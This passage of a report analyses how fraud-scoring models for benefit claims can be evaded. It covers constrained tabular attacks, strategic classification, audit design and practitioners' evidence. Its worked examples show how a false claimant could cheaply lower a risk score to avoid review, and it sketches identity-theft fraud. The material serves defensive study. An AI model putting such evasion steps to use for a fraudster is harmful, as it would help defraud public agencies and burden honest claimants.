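Researchers developed much of this mathematics using images, where an attacker can change any pixel independently of the rest. A benefit claim is a row in a table, and an attacker has much less freedom to change its entries.

The claimant cannot change some fields, such as a date of birth that the agency already holds. Other fields depend on each other: annual income has to agree with monthly income, and a household of three cannot include four children. Many accept only whole numbers or fixed categories. The agency may also compute a feature itself, as with income mismatch. *TabularBench* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) gives the example of credit scoring, where the applicant can alter some of the model's features while the lender derives others. If an altered record breaks a known relation between fields, a monitoring system can quarantine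 it before it benefits the claimant.

Researchers built these restrictions into attack methods gradually. *Constrained Adaptive Attack* (2024) describes how early attacks concentrated on less important features, later ones respected locked fields, data types and ranges, and the next ones also preserved the relations between fields. During this period, some researchers proposed weighing the cost of each change against its benefit, which is close to how economists see the applicant.

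Numerical distance is also a poor guide to how odd an altered record looks. A small change to a photograph tends to be hard to see, but a small change to a table can produce a combination that no real person has, such as a 19-year-old with a 15-year-old current account and a mortgage. *Crafting Imperceptible On-Manifold Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data* (2025) shows this on the standard Adult dataset, where records altered by an image-style attack visibly depart from the original distribution. *TabAttackBench* (2025) therefore scores attacks on how hard they are to notice as well as on how often they succeed. However, when *Constrained Adaptive Attack* appeared, nobody had checked the proposed measures of stealth against human judgement, so it was unclear whether they reflected what a caseworker would notice.

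Biggio and Roli's formulation can represent a locked field by setting its lower and upper limits to its current value. Locking a field has a large effect on the invented claim. The next table gives the smallest change that escapes review under the original formula and under the retrained one from the previous section, which had weights of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1.

| Features the claimant can change | Original formula | Retrained formula |
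|---|---|---|
| All three | 0.37 | 0.15 |
| Account newness and filing time | 0.43 | 0.86 |
| Income mismatch and filing time | 0.64 | 0.15 |
| Filing time only | Impossible | Impossible |

If the attacker keeps her lie intact, the retrained formula is twice as hard to evade as the old one. A tester who allowed every feature to change would conclude that retraining had made the formula weaker, because the distance falls from 0.37 to 0.15. But the smallest change that evades the new formula lowers the income mismatch, which means giving up part of the fraud. An agency that keeps the original weights could defend itself by confirming with the bank when the account opened. The attacker would then have to cut her income mismatch from 0.6 to about 0.07 (third row), which would leave little of the fraud.

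### How tabular models hold up under attack

TabularBench is the fullest published test of these questions. Simonetto and colleagues looked for public datasets that came from real applications and had both a yes-or-no outcome to predict and known relations between fields. Only five qualified, covering credit scoring, botnet traffic, malware, phishing addresses and survival in intensive care. They trained five neural-network designs for tabular data on each dataset, with and without added synthetic data, producing more than 200 models in total.

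The attack, called CAA, first uses a gradient method that penalises any change that breaks a relation between fields and repairs the record after every step. Where this fails, it runs a slower genetic search, which generates candidate records and keeps those that best fool the model, differ least from the original and break the fewest relations.

Credit scoring is the closest of the five to a benefits decision. Its dataset has about 1.2 million loan requests, with 28 features and nine relations between those features. Each cell below gives the percentage of cases that a model classified correctly before the attack and then under it. The last column shows the results of adversarial training, which generates attacks during training and adds them to the data with their correct labels.

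| Model design | Standard training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer | 69.5 → 7.9 | 73.9 → 70.3 |
| RLN | 68.3 → 0.0 | 69.5 → 63.0 |
| VIME | 67.0 → 2.4 | 65.5 → 10.4 |
| STG | 66.4 → 53.6 | 15.6 → 12.1 |
| TabNet | 67.4 → 0.4 | 0.0 → 0.0 |

With standard training, the accuracy of the five designs varies by about three points on unmodified data and by more than 50 points under attack. An agency that chose by accuracy on unmodified data would probably pick TabTransformer over STG, although TabTransformer's accuracy under attack is 7.9 per cent and STG's is 53.6 per cent. Adversarial training greatly improves two designs, hardly helps a third and badly harms the other two.

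The last row also suggests that the percentages cover only the class that the attacker wants to escape, here the requests that the lender ought to reject. An overall accuracy of 0.0 would be almost impossible, because even a classifier that gave every applicant the same answer would be right about one of the two groups. If the percentages do cover only that class, a model that rejected everybody would score 100 per cent before and after the attack. TabTransformer's improvement from 7.9 to 70.3 would then mean that it rejected more of the bad loans, but would not show how many good borrowers it turned away, the equivalent of honest claimants in a benefits office.

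Results on the other datasets varied widely. The malware models lost at most two points even with standard training, but on phishing addresses, where attacks had to satisfy only 14 relations between fields, TabTransformer fell from 93.6 to 8.9 per cent. Simonetto and colleagues also found that robustness to an attack that ignored such relations was a poor predictor of robustness to one that satisfied them, unless the models had undergone adversarial training. The invented claim behaved similarly when its income field was locked.

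TabularBench covers only neural networks, although its background section acknowledges that random forests and XGBoost, two methods based on decision trees, often do better on tables. *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues, 2025) adds both methods and a newer kind of model, the tabular foundation model. Such a model has already been trained on vast amounts of synthetic data and takes labelled cases as examples alongside each new case, so an agency could use it without the usual training. Under CAA, on the same credit task, two of these models kept 8.5 and 10.2 per cent accuracy, against 52.6 for STG. Attacks built on a foundation model also worked against random forests and XGBoost, so an attacker with a small amount of similar data could use a foundation model as a ready-made substitute for the agency's model.

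Djilani and colleagues say that they count only the class of interest. They also report 81.5 per cent for an adversarially trained STG, compared with 12.1 per cent in TabularBench's main results. The same design can evidently be almost useless or fairly robust depending on how developers train it, so a published score for a design cannot replace testing the model an agency has built.

These experiments assume strong attackers, with more knowledge and capability than a DWP claimant has. Djilani and colleagues give theirs the model's weights and its example cases. In *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models*, Nassiri, Challa and colleagues (2026) give theirs only the probabilities that the model returns, and train a substitute model on them. They also compare each attack with random noise of the same size, to check whether it succeeds by design or only because the model is unstable. On network-intrusion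 data, the attack beat the noise in most settings against two foundation models and XGBoost. But it could edit every feature, so the paper treats the result as a weakness in the model and doesn't claim that real network traffic could exploit it.

### What the worst-case assumption buys, and what it costs

The main reason to assume a fully informed attacker is that defences that assumed less have been broken. Vassilev and colleagues list one paper that bypassed ten methods of detecting manipulated inputs and another that defeated 13 defences. In both, the attackers tailored their method to each defence, a test the defence's inventors had often not tried. A model that withstands a white-box attack should also withstand anyone who knows less and can change no more, including a former employee or a ring that has pieced the rule together, so the agency need not guess which of the six attackers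 it will face.

The assumption can send many more claims to review. Suppose the invented agency wants to keep catching every claim it flags today, even after a change of 0.37 in any direction. Such a change can lower a score by 0.23, so the agency has to lower the threshold from 0.5 to 0.27. The share of all possible feature combinations that go to review then rises from 50 to 89 per cent. An honest claimant with unremarkable values of (0.4, 0.2, 0.2) scores 0.30 and now goes to review. Real claims would not be spread evenly over the combinations, but some increase is unavoidable when the only defence is to move the threshold.

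Retraining is a less crude defence, but it also has drawbacks. According to Vassilev and colleagues, adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on ordinary cases, takes a lot of computing, and involves trade-offs between robustness and fairness. The credit results were mixed, since TabTransformer improved on untouched data while STG collapsed. Another defence rejects inputs that lie far from anything in the training data. Biggio and Roli note that a stricter setting catches more attacks but also turns away more legitimate cases. In a public service, the people least like the training data may include recent arrivals and others with unusual lives.

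An agency bears these costs every day, whether or not a white-box attacker ever appears. They are easier to justify where one successful attack does great harm, as in border security, than where the loss is a small advance that the department can recover from later payments.

### Whether anyone makes tiny changes

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, accept that attackers exist but object to the kind of attacker that most of the research had assumed. They found well over fifty papers in which the attacker receives a randomly chosen input and may alter it only slightly. They looked for a real product or service where an attacker would have to make changes too small to notice, and found no compelling example.

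Their best-known example concerns road signs. Researchers had shown that carefully designed stickers could make a vision system misread a stop sign. Knocking the sign over takes less effort, requires no knowledge of machine learning and works every time. Self-driving cars have to cope with missing signs anyway, because the wind blows signs down.

Gilmer and colleagues propose describing attackers by what they are free to submit. The most restricted attacker must make a change that nobody can detect. Others may alter the input visibly as long as its content survives, submit anything that looks genuine, or submit anything that carries a required payload, such as a spammer's advertisement. The least restricted attacker may submit anything at all.

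A fraudulent benefit claim fits the payload description best, because it must result in a payment to the right account and look genuine if a caseworker reads it. It usually has no original either. The claimant at 0.73 could have started with the version that scores 0.40, leaving no earlier claim to compare it with. The distance of 0.37 therefore measures a change that she need not make. It has some meaning when a person reapplies after a refusal, since the agency can then compare the two claims and ask what changed.

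Biggio and Roli had already answered part of this. They say the main misconception about evasion is that adversarial examples should be minimally altered. They trace it to work on how sensitive neural networks are, which was never meant to assess security. A security test should let the attacker do as much damage as possible within the feasible changes, then widen the limits to find where the model fails. Testing only small changes covers just the start of that range. Gilmer and colleagues exempt the older research on spam, malware and network intrusion from their criticism, and Biggio and Roli's scheme comes from that research.

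The objection therefore rules out the fixed small limit, but not the description by goal, knowledge and capability. Small-change tests are still useful when a model fails them, because a model that fails under a small change that an applicant could really make will also fail against applicants who can change more. Passing is much less informative, because the next applicant may exceed the limit.

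For a benefits agency, the more useful test is whether any combination of details that a dishonest applicant could actually bring about would get the claim paid. The earlier finding that 44 per cent of combinations of account newness and filing time let the false claim through is a crude version of this test, and it involves no measure of distance. Caseworkers and fraud investigators would have to help list the feasible changes, since a security tester is unlikely to know how easily someone can get hold of an old bank account. Even a good list would not show how much time or effort each change takes, and a claimant can file at noon far more easily than keep an account open for a year.

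## The economic view: an applicant who weighs the cost of changing the data

A claimant can easily file at noon, but getting an older bank account may require money or a long wait. Economists base their model of the adversary on such differences. They assume that most people who respond to a score are self-interested and don't want to harm the agency.

Many of these people break no rule. Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018) point out in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* that even creditworthy Americans routinely open credit lines just to raise their credit scores. A security model without costs would treat such a borrower much like a forger and expect both to make any change within their power. The economic model predicts that people make the least costly change that gets them a better decision, and change nothing when even that costs too much. It also gives the agency options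 besides strengthening the classifier, such as making misleading changes more costly or honest behaviour less costly. Only field evidence can show how many people weigh costs in this way.

### From spam filters to published rules

The idea reached machine learning through work on spam filtering. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) described a game between a filter and a spammer, in which the spammer earns something from each spam email that gets through but bears a cost for each change made to an email. If the cheapest successful disguise costs more than the email would earn, the spammer leaves the email as it is.

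In one experiment, the spammer gained 20 for each delivered email and lost 1 for each word added, so they could pad each email with up to 20 innocent words. The filter was a naive Bayes classifier, which treats each word as a separate piece of evidence. It missed 94 of 481 spam emails in their original form and all 481 after padding. Dalvi and colleagues then built a filter that accounted for the padding. For each incoming email, it calculated which spam emails a spammer adding as few words as possible would have turned into that text, and counted their likelihood as evidence of spam. This filter missed 93 of the padded emails and flagged no legitimate ones, whereas the old filter flagged two.

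The result rests on the generous assumptions that the new filter had the spammer's exact costs and that the spammer believed the old filter was still running. When Dalvi and colleagues let the two sides keep responding to each other, the filter's performance never settled. Once padding words had appeared in enough spam, the filter treated them as signs of spam, so the spammer dropped them, and a round later the filter treated them as harmless again. An agency that retrains its model each year on the latest frauds could see a similar swing.

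Only the spammer changes data in this game. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) lets everyone change their data, including people who deserve a good decision. Its opening example is a school that learns from past data that children from homes with many books do well. Once the school uses the number of books to choose its pupils, parents can fill an attic with unread books.

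In their model the agency moves first and publishes a rule f, which gives 1 for a favourable decision and −1 for an unfavourable one. A person whose original features are x then considers every alternative x′ and picks the one with the highest value of

f(x′) − cost(x, x′)

This choice is the person's best response. Moving from refusal (−1) to acceptance (1) gains 2, so someone the rule would refuse makes a change only if an acceptable x′ costs less than 2. Someone it already accepts does nothing. The agency anticipates these responses and looks for the rule that will make the most correct decisions once everyone has responded. Many real agencies keep their rules hidden, so applicants have to guess and may incur the cost of changes that achieve nothing.

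### The cheapest change and the shortest change

The false claim from the earlier sections scored 0.73, and the invented agency reviews any claim that scores above 0.5. Suppose that lowering a feature by one unit costs the claimant 40 for account newness, 30 for income mismatch and 2 for filing time. An older account costs money, a smaller income mismatch means a smaller lie and so a smaller gain, and filing at a normal hour is a minor nuisance. Lowd and Meek use a cost function of this form in *Adversarial Learning*, with a fixed cost per unit of change in each feature.

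| Feature | Weight in the score | Cost per unit | Cost of lowering the score by 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account newness | 0.5 | 40 | 8 |
| Income mismatch | 0.3 | 30 | 10 |
| Filing time | 0.2 | 2 | 1 |

The claimant should start with the feature that has the lowest figure in the last column.

1. She reduces filing time from 0.5 to 0. The score falls by 0.10 to 0.63, at a cost of 1.
2. The score still has to fall by 0.13. The next cheapest feature is account newness, which she must lower by 0.13 / 0.5 = 0.26, at a cost of 10.4.
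3. Her total cost is 11.4, and her claim is now (0.64, 0.6, 0), which scores exactly 0.5.

The shortest change from the previous section lowered all three features and had a length of 0.37. At these prices it costs 17.8. The cheapest change has a length of 0.56, which is about 50% longer, but it costs over a third less and leaves the lie about income untouched. If escaping review is worth 15 to the claimant, an analyst who calculated the cost of only the shortest change would wrongly conclude that she would not change her data.

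Measuring distance in the ordinary way treats all features as equally hard to change, which is seldom true of a benefit claim. The last column of the table is a better guide to which features an agency can trust. Filing time carries a fifth of the weight but gives almost no protection, because anyone can remove its whole contribution with almost no effort. The feature is more likely to harm an honest person who files at night without knowing that it matters than a well-informed liar.

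A feature can also lose its protection if the formula gives it too much weight. The retrained formula, with weights of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1, gives the false claim a score of 0.62. Lowering the score by 0.1 through income mismatch now costs only 3.75, because each unit of change in that feature moves the score much further. The claimant can escape review at a cost of 3.6 by resetting her filing time and trimming her income mismatch from 0.6 to about 0.51. Keeping the whole lie would cost her 29, so the new formula pushes her to lie slightly less.

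### Setting the weights by cost

Hardt and colleagues' remedy for costs of this general kind is to make the weights proportional to the costs. In the claims example the ratio is 40 to 30 to 2, so account newness would get about 56 per cent of the weight, income mismatch 42 per cent and filing time just under 3 per cent. Every way of lowering the score would then cost the claimant the same per point. The agency would need its old cases only to set the threshold.

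It is odd that the old cases do not affect the weights, but this follows from how Hardt and colleagues define a linear cost. Under their definition, making one feature worse offsets the cost of improving another. People can therefore rearrange their features freely as long as the total cost is zero, and the agency learns nothing from any pattern they can change this way. In benefit claims, however, filing at 3 a.m. does not make it easier to get a bank account, so patterns across features may still carry information.

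Taken literally, the remedy would also give account newness the largest weight merely because it is expensive to change, whether or not new accounts have anything to do with fraud. That would count against honest applicants with new accounts. It makes sense to distrust a feature that anyone can alter, but a high cost of change isn't enough to justify relying on a feature.

Finding the best rule is feasible when costs are what Hardt and colleagues call separable, meaning that moving from one state to another costs the difference between the values assigned to the two states. For general costs, they prove that even getting close to the best rule is NP-hard, so no known method can do it in reasonable time on every large problem. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) strengthens this result by showing that, under a standard assumption about computation, even a local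 optimum, a rule that no small adjustment would improve, can take impractically long to find. Anyone can do the sums by hand with three features, but an agency with hundreds of features and realistic costs will have to settle for an approximation.

A rough estimate of the cost of changing the data may be good enough. Hardt and colleagues tested their method on spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, using a rough estimate of the revenue that spammers lose when they alter a message. Their method beat a standard classifier even when the estimate was quite inaccurate and there was only a little gaming. But spam is a favourable case because a spammer's costs are mostly lost sales, which are easier to estimate than the cost of borrowing somebody's bank account.

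### Gaming and improvement

Parents can turn a school's refusal into an acceptance by gaming or by improvement. Buying books that the child never reads is gaming, because it changes the data but not how well prepared the child is, which is what the school cares about. Paying for lessons may prepare the child better, so it counts as improvement, and the school should welcome only this kind of change.

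Hardt and colleagues' basic model does not include this difference. Every decision is judged against the person's original features, so admitting a child who had caught up through lessons would count as an error. Later researchers have tried to correct this. According to the review of earlier work in *Strategic Classification Made Practical* (2021), some have studied how a rule can encourage useful effort, and others have tied the rule to the causes of the outcome.

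An agency often can't tell from the data alone whether someone's behaviour has really improved or they are gaming the system. A provider whom Medicare flags for billing more than 24 hours of care in a day can stop inventing appointments or spread the invented ones over a week. The daily total falls either way, and only evidence from outside the bills, such as interviews with patients, can show which happened.

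In many benefit decisions a claimant has little to improve, since the income being assessed is already a fact. The nearest equivalent to improvement is correcting the record. An honest claimant whose income mismatch comes from an employer's late report can ask the employer to fix it, and her score falls because the agency's information is now more accurate. A rule that made such corrections harder to stop gaming would defeat its own purpose.

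### What a stricter rule costs honest people

Milli and colleagues measure the social burden of a decision rule, which earlier work on strategic classification had left out. This is the average cost that people who deserve a favourable decision would have to bear to get one. They prove, for a broad class of cost functions, that an agency must trade accuracy against this burden. Compared with the threshold that would be most accurate if nobody changed their data, any stricter threshold that improves accuracy once people respond also raises the social burden.

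The honest newcomer in the claims example shows why. Her values of (0.9, 0.3, 0.2) gave her a score of 0.58. If escaping review is worth 15 to the false claimant, the agency has to lower the threshold for flagging to 0.455 to make escape unprofitable. The next table gives the false claimant's cheapest way to escape review under each threshold.

| Claimant | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.455 |
|---|---|---|
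| False claim scoring 0.73 | 11.4 | 15.0 |
| Honest newcomer scoring 0.58 | 3.6 | 7.2 |
| Honest newcomer for whom every change costs twice as much | 7.2 | 14.4 |

The stricter rule, at 0.455, deters the false claimant because she would gain nothing by changing her data. But it doubles the cost to the honest newcomer. It also doubles the gap between the two newcomers, from 3.6 to 7.2, though their claims are identical and only their circumstances differ. For example, one may have a relative with an old joint account, while the other knows nobody in the country.

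Milli and colleagues prove that the gap grows in this way whenever one group faces proportionally higher costs than another. They find the same effect when costs are equal but deserving members of one group tend to have worse-looking data. Their example is spelling and grammar on job applications. Mistakes may suggest carelessness in a native speaker, but a careful applicant who learned English later also makes some, and a rule that treats all mistakes alike will underrate her. A rule that treats all new accounts alike will similarly underrate someone who has just arrived.

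They illustrate the second effect with 301,536 US credit scores. Black borrowers who repaid their debts tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who did. If each point costs the same to gain, raising the score required for a loan therefore burdens creditworthy black borrowers more than creditworthy white borrowers. The scores are real but the cost per point is assumed, so the study shows the direction of the effect but not its size in money.

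*Strategic Classification Made Practical* credits Hu and colleagues (2019) with showing that a classifier can make it more costly for some people than for others to change their data. The paper also adds a term to the training process that lets developers trade some accuracy for a better social outcome.

An agency need not choose the threshold that is most accurate for its own purposes. Milli and colleagues discuss an aid organisation that distributes help after a disaster. People in real need may find it very costly to change their data, which is a reason for a lenient rule, but any aid given to someone who games the rule leaves less for those in need. They recommend a threshold between the lenient extreme and the most accurate one. They also suggest tightening a new rule gradually, since people take time to learn how it works. Their example is a group of romance authors who traded tips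 in private chats on how to game Amazon's book recommendations.

Milli and colleagues assume that a refusal is final, but a flagged benefits claimant usually gets a review, which limits the burden on honest people. If waiting for the review costs the honest newcomer only 2, she should ignore the score and wait, because the cheapest change would cost her 3.6. Her burden would still be 2 under the stricter threshold. A faster and more accurate review would then protect honest people without helping a liar whom the reviewers would refuse anyway. DWP's median extra wait of one day suggests that the limit is low for most people whose advances staff approve, but it is far higher for an honest person whom the reviewers refuse by mistake.

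### Audits as a price on false statements

Until recently, most models of strategic classification let the agency choose only its decision rule. If applicants could easily fake a feature, the agency had to give it less weight or drop it, even when it was informative about honest applicants. Real agencies can also audit what applicants tell them. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (Ebrahimi and Franceschetti, September 2026) lets the agency choose the rule and the audits together.

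Their model separates improvement, which changes a person's true features, from gaming, which changes only the features the agency observes. For each feature that people can fake, the agency sets the probability of detection and what happens to anyone it catches. An applicant therefore compares the cost of improving with the cost of faking plus the expected loss from getting caught.

In their worked example, a lender looks at income, a credential and self-reported assets. Applicants can earn the credential but not forge it. They can raise their income honestly or inflate it on paper, and they can misstate their assets. Acceptance is worth 1, rejection 0 and getting caught −1, so a faker who is caught ends up 2 worse off than one who succeeds. The table shows the total cost of each route at two levels of detection.

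| Route to acceptance | Cost of the change alone | Total cost, detection 0.05 | Total cost, detection 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earn the credential | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Raise income honestly | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Fake income | 0.3 | 0.4 | 1.1 |
| Fake assets | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1.0 |

The applicant fakes her assets when the lender does little checking and earns the credential when it does more, even though her character, her costs and the lender's rule stay the same. Whether people game a feature therefore depends partly on how the institution checks it.

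A detection rate of 0.4 is higher than the lender needs. Faking assets costs 0.4 less than getting the credential, but each percentage point of detection adds 0.02 to the cost of faking them, so a rate of 0.2 removes the advantage. For income, a rate of 0.15 is enough. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti argue that an agency should aim for about the rate needed to deter gaming and no higher, because audits sometimes accuse honest people.

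An audit of the account's age and the filing time would not expose the false claimant at the invented agency, because she really did obtain an older account and file at noon. Her only false statement is about her income, so the agency has to verify that.

Suppose the agency checks the income behind a random share of the claims that it would otherwise pay without review. Without these audits, a false claimant receives a payment worth 15 and changing her other data costs her 11.4, so she makes a profit of 3.6. If an audit catches her, she loses the payment and pays a penalty of 15, a total loss of 30. An audit rate of 12 per cent therefore gives her an expected loss of 0.12 × 30 = 3.6, which cancels the profit.

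Lowering the threshold to 0.455 also removed 3.6 from her profit, but it added 3.6 to the honest newcomer's cost of avoiding review. If the audits are accurate, the honest newcomer loses only the time a check takes. DWP's random sample of low-risk requests resembles such an audit, but a sample large enough to measure the model's errors may be too small to deter anyone.

An applicant responds only to the product of the detection rate and the loss. If the agency raised the penalty from 15 to 60, it could cut the audit rate to 4.8 per cent and deter the same claimant with far fewer staff. If audits wrongly accuse one in a hundred of the honest people they cover, the average loss per honest claimant is the same under both policies. But under the harsher one, 40 per cent as many people are wrongly accused, and each loses 75 instead of 30. Someone who has applied for an advance to buy food can't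 afford to lose that much. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti find that an institution that does not bear the harm of false accusations will prefer severe penalties and few checks, while a planner who counts that harm will prefer milder penalties and more checks.

The agency can also make it easier for applicants to be honest. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti cite an earlier study that found it could be worth spending part of an audit budget on subsidies for honest behaviour. For a benefits office, that could mean helping people obtain missing documents.

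### Planning for the worst response to an audit

Das, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, ask which statements an agency should check when there is no classifier. Their example is Supplemental Security Income, a monthly US benefit limited to people with less than $2,000 in countable assets. Verifying every claim would cost too much, so the agency announces the probability that it will audit each possible report.

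Suppose applicants report one of two levels of need, which pay 1 and 2, and the penalty for falsely claiming the higher level is 4. An applicant who deserves 1 gets 1 if she tells the truth and, on average, 2 minus 4 times the audit rate if she lies. She therefore prefers the truth once the audit rate is above a quarter. Applicants who deserve 2 have no reason to lie, whatever the audit rate.

Das and colleagues prove that this pattern holds with any number of levels. Everyone who lies reports the level with the best return after allowing for audits. People lie if their honest payment is below that return, and otherwise they tell the truth. An agency should therefore look for false reports among the levels that pay well relative to their audit rate, and expect them to come from people entitled to little or nothing.

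At an audit rate of exactly a quarter, the person who deserves 1 is indifferent between lying and telling the truth. Many economic models assume that people in this position do what the planner wants. Das and colleagues assume that they do whatever is worst for the agency, which brings some of the security view's caution into the economic model. The agency then has to audit slightly more than a quarter of the high reports. There is no best rate, because any rate above a quarter could be made slightly lower and cheaper and still deter lying, but a rate of exactly a quarter would not deter it.

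They also compare fixed audit rates with rates that the agency adjusts after seeing all the claims. Adjusting brings no benefit under their assumptions, one of which is that no single applicant can affect the overall pattern of reports. That assumption is reasonable for individual claimants but doubtful for a fraud ring that files hundreds of claims in a week, so an agency worried about fraud rings has a reason to keep watching the pattern.

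The two papers from 2026 disagree about penalties. In Das and colleagues' model, a higher penalty can only help the agency and social welfare. In Ebrahimi and Franceschetti's, deterrence can go too far. They differ because they make different assumptions about errors, and Das and colleagues assume that only people who misreported are penalised. Benefits agencies are closer to Ebrahimi and Franceschetti's case, because DWP's count of fraud and Medicare's count of improper payments can both include people who have not been shown to have lied. An agency that can't reliably tell a liar from someone with a missing document should therefore not rely on Das and colleagues' result.

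### When nobody knows the costs

The figures of 40, 30 and 2 are made up, and a real agency does not know what an old bank account costs a fraudster or how much a particular claimant values an unreviewed payment. Dalvi and colleagues concede that the two sides are unlikely to know each other's costs in practice, and hope that rough guesses will be good enough. Lowd and Meek object that the same work also assumes the attacker knows the classifier perfectly, which is equally unrealistic.

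*Adversarial Machine Learning: Perspectives from Adversarial Risk Analysis* (Ríos Insua, Naveiro and colleagues, 2020) proposes a way to proceed without these figures. Adversarial risk analysis examines the problem from one party's side, here the agency's. The agency models the attacker's decision and puts a probability distribution on each quantity it doesn't know, including what the attacker wants and believes. It draws many sets of values from these distributions and works out the attacker's best response to each. This gives a forecast of how likely each attack is. The agency then chooses the defence with the best expected result under that forecast.

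A small version of the claims example can be worked out by hand. Suppose the agency thinks that lowering account newness by a full unit might cost the claimant 20, 40 or 80, and that escaping review might be worth 10, 15 or 25 to her. It treats all nine combinations as equally likely and keeps the other costs as before. The table gives her best response for each combination at the threshold of 0.5. Whenever she changes anything, she also files at a normal hour.

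| Cost of account newness per unit | Escaping review is worth 10 | Worth 15 | Worth 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Gets an older account | Gets an older account | Gets an older account |
| 40 | Changes nothing | Gets an older account | Gets an older account |
| 80 | Changes nothing | Tells a smaller lie | Tells a smaller lie |

The agency should expect a five in nine chance that she gets an older account, a two in nine chance that she shrinks the lie, and a two in nine chance that she leaves the claim alone. With many claimants, the same figures can represent the share of a varied population that makes each choice.

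With a single guess for each cost, lowering the threshold to 0.455 stopped the false claimant completely. Across the nine combinations, it only reduces her chance of evading review from seven in nine to five in nine. Random income checks on 12 per cent of paid claims, with the same penalty of 15, also reduce it to five in nine. Neither measure can therefore be relied on to stop her, but the audits are still better than a stricter threshold because they work as well against her and add less to the honest newcomer's burden.

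Ríos Insua and colleagues report a test in which an attacker added one innocent word to each spam email. The attack cut the accuracy of a naive Bayes filter from 88.6 to 76.1 per cent, and the filter missed half the spam. A filter built with adversarial risk analysis was 91.9 per cent accurate under the same attack and missed 17.7 per cent of the spam. This was slightly more accurate than the ordinary filter on untouched emails, which the researchers attribute to a general benefit of allowing for an adversary in the design. The test used only one very simple attack, so it is better evidence that the method works than that it copes with a bad forecast of the attacker's behaviour.

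The method has its own difficulty, a regress of beliefs. What the claimant does depends on what she thinks the agency checks, which depends on what she thinks the agency expects of her, and so on. Ríos Insua and colleagues stop the regress where the agency has no information left, and use a distribution there that favours no particular answer. An agency would probably reach that point quickly.

Probabilities also don't supply facts the agency lacks. If it is badly wrong about the price of an old account, a spread of values around the wrong figure will mislead it almost as much as the figure alone. But the agency can use the forecast to see which unknowns matter. In the table, a claimant who can get an old account cheaply evades review however little she gains by it, so the agency would learn more from asking investigators about the trade in accounts than from studying claimants' motives.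 The forecast also covers only the changes the agency thought to list, and a thief who applies in the name of someone with a good record doesn't have to make any of them.

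## The practitioners' view: attackers who go around the model

A thief copies a victim's income from a leaked tax file, rents a long-held bank account from its owner and applies for a benefit in the victim's name in mid-afternoon. At the invented agency, the claim might have the values (0.1, 0.1, 0.1) and therefore a score of 0.10, so the agency pays it without a review. The thief doesn't need to know anything about the model's weights, and the score is reasonable for the person named on the form.

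Fraud investigators and security staff expect most serious attackers to work in roughly this way, using stolen identities, forged documents, calls to a helpline when the website refuses them, and a high volume of attempts. If they are right, an agency that spends its budget on protecting the score against calculated changes is defending against a method that few criminals use. The hardened model would still give the thief's claim a low score.

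### Why a criminal might ignore the mathematics

*Attacking Machine Learning Systems* (Schneier on Security, 2023) uses a comparison with encryption to support the earlier point that ordinary software is the easier target. Even ciphers that academics call broken often remain usable, because breaking into the computer is easier than repeatedly breaking the mathematics. Likewise, copying a model from the machine that stores it is easier than rebuilding it from its answers.

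The comparison fits model theft better than evasion. Breaking a cipher can take enormous computing power, but the false claimant at the invented agency lowered her score from 0.73 to 0.40 just by using an older account and filing at a normal time.

Practitioners also argue from cost. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) quotes Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos. He thinks the expensive part of an attack is building a tool that produces many different attacks with no pattern to give them away, rather than finding the change that fools a model. Berlin also asked why his company should give this threat priority when so many attacks of more common kinds already got past detection.

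### Evidence from working detectors

The title of that paper refers to evasion that follows the gradient, the slope of the model's score. Apruzzese and colleagues, most of whom worked for technology or security companies, looked for signs that criminals use this method. In slides from a 2023 talk, they reported finding no such case in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of AI failures.

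They then asked a security company for data from its phishing detector, which uses deep learning to spot fake websites. In July 2022 alone, the detector flagged about 9,000 pages as uncertain and passed them to human experts. The researchers went through these pages by hand. The vast majority were unlike anything in the training data. In a small subset of the rest, the researchers found tricks that phishers have used for decades, and no sign that the attackers had used gradients.

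This sample contains only pages that the detector was unsure about, so it misses any attack that made the detector confidently wrong, as a well-designed attack would. Biggio and Roli's preferred attacker, who pushes the score as far as the budget allows, would not appear among the 9,000 pages. The study shows that crude methods cause trouble for a modern detector, but it could not have found the most successful attacks, whether crude or sophisticated.

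A second case study describes how Facebook filters spam. Each post passes through up to four layers, and the first layers block large-scale attacks, such as a flood of test posts. Every layer combines machine learning with other techniques, and few posts reach the last one, where deep learning is most useful. The spammer must get past all four and may not get a quick or clear response. Apruzzese and colleagues call such a system "invisible" because ordinary users may not know that anything happened, let alone why. DWP's model nearly fits this description, since neither the claimant nor the reviewer learns the score.

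The third study looked at a 2021 contest in which teams had to fool a phishing detector with as few queries as possible. The winners needed 320 queries but submitted last, while the third-place team needed 608 and submitted first. Both relied on what they knew about phishing. Counting queries, as researchers usually do, leaves out the attacker's time, which may matter more. The contest also shows that people can fool a learned detector in a few hundred attempts without calculating a gradient.

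Academic research had paid little attention to these matters. Of 1,549 papers at the four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021, Apruzzese and colleagues classed 88 as adversarial machine learning. Of these, 89 per cent tested only neural networks and 63 per cent dealt with computer vision. Only three gave a cost in money, and none measured human effort.

Later papers have mostly added arguments. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), a paper on detecting network intrusions, cites earlier work by Apruzzese for the statement that nobody has concrete evidence of a real intruder using gradients. It considers the most practical attack to be simple changes made without any knowledge of the model. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) accepts that real attackers may not compute gradients, but points out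 that they could make changes at random, keep the one that worked best and start again from there.

That reply considerably narrows the practitioners' position. A fraud ring that files varied claims and copies the ones that get paid is attacking the model, even if it uses little mathematics. Evidence that attackers don't compute gradients therefore doesn't show that they don't evade the model.

### What outsiders can reach

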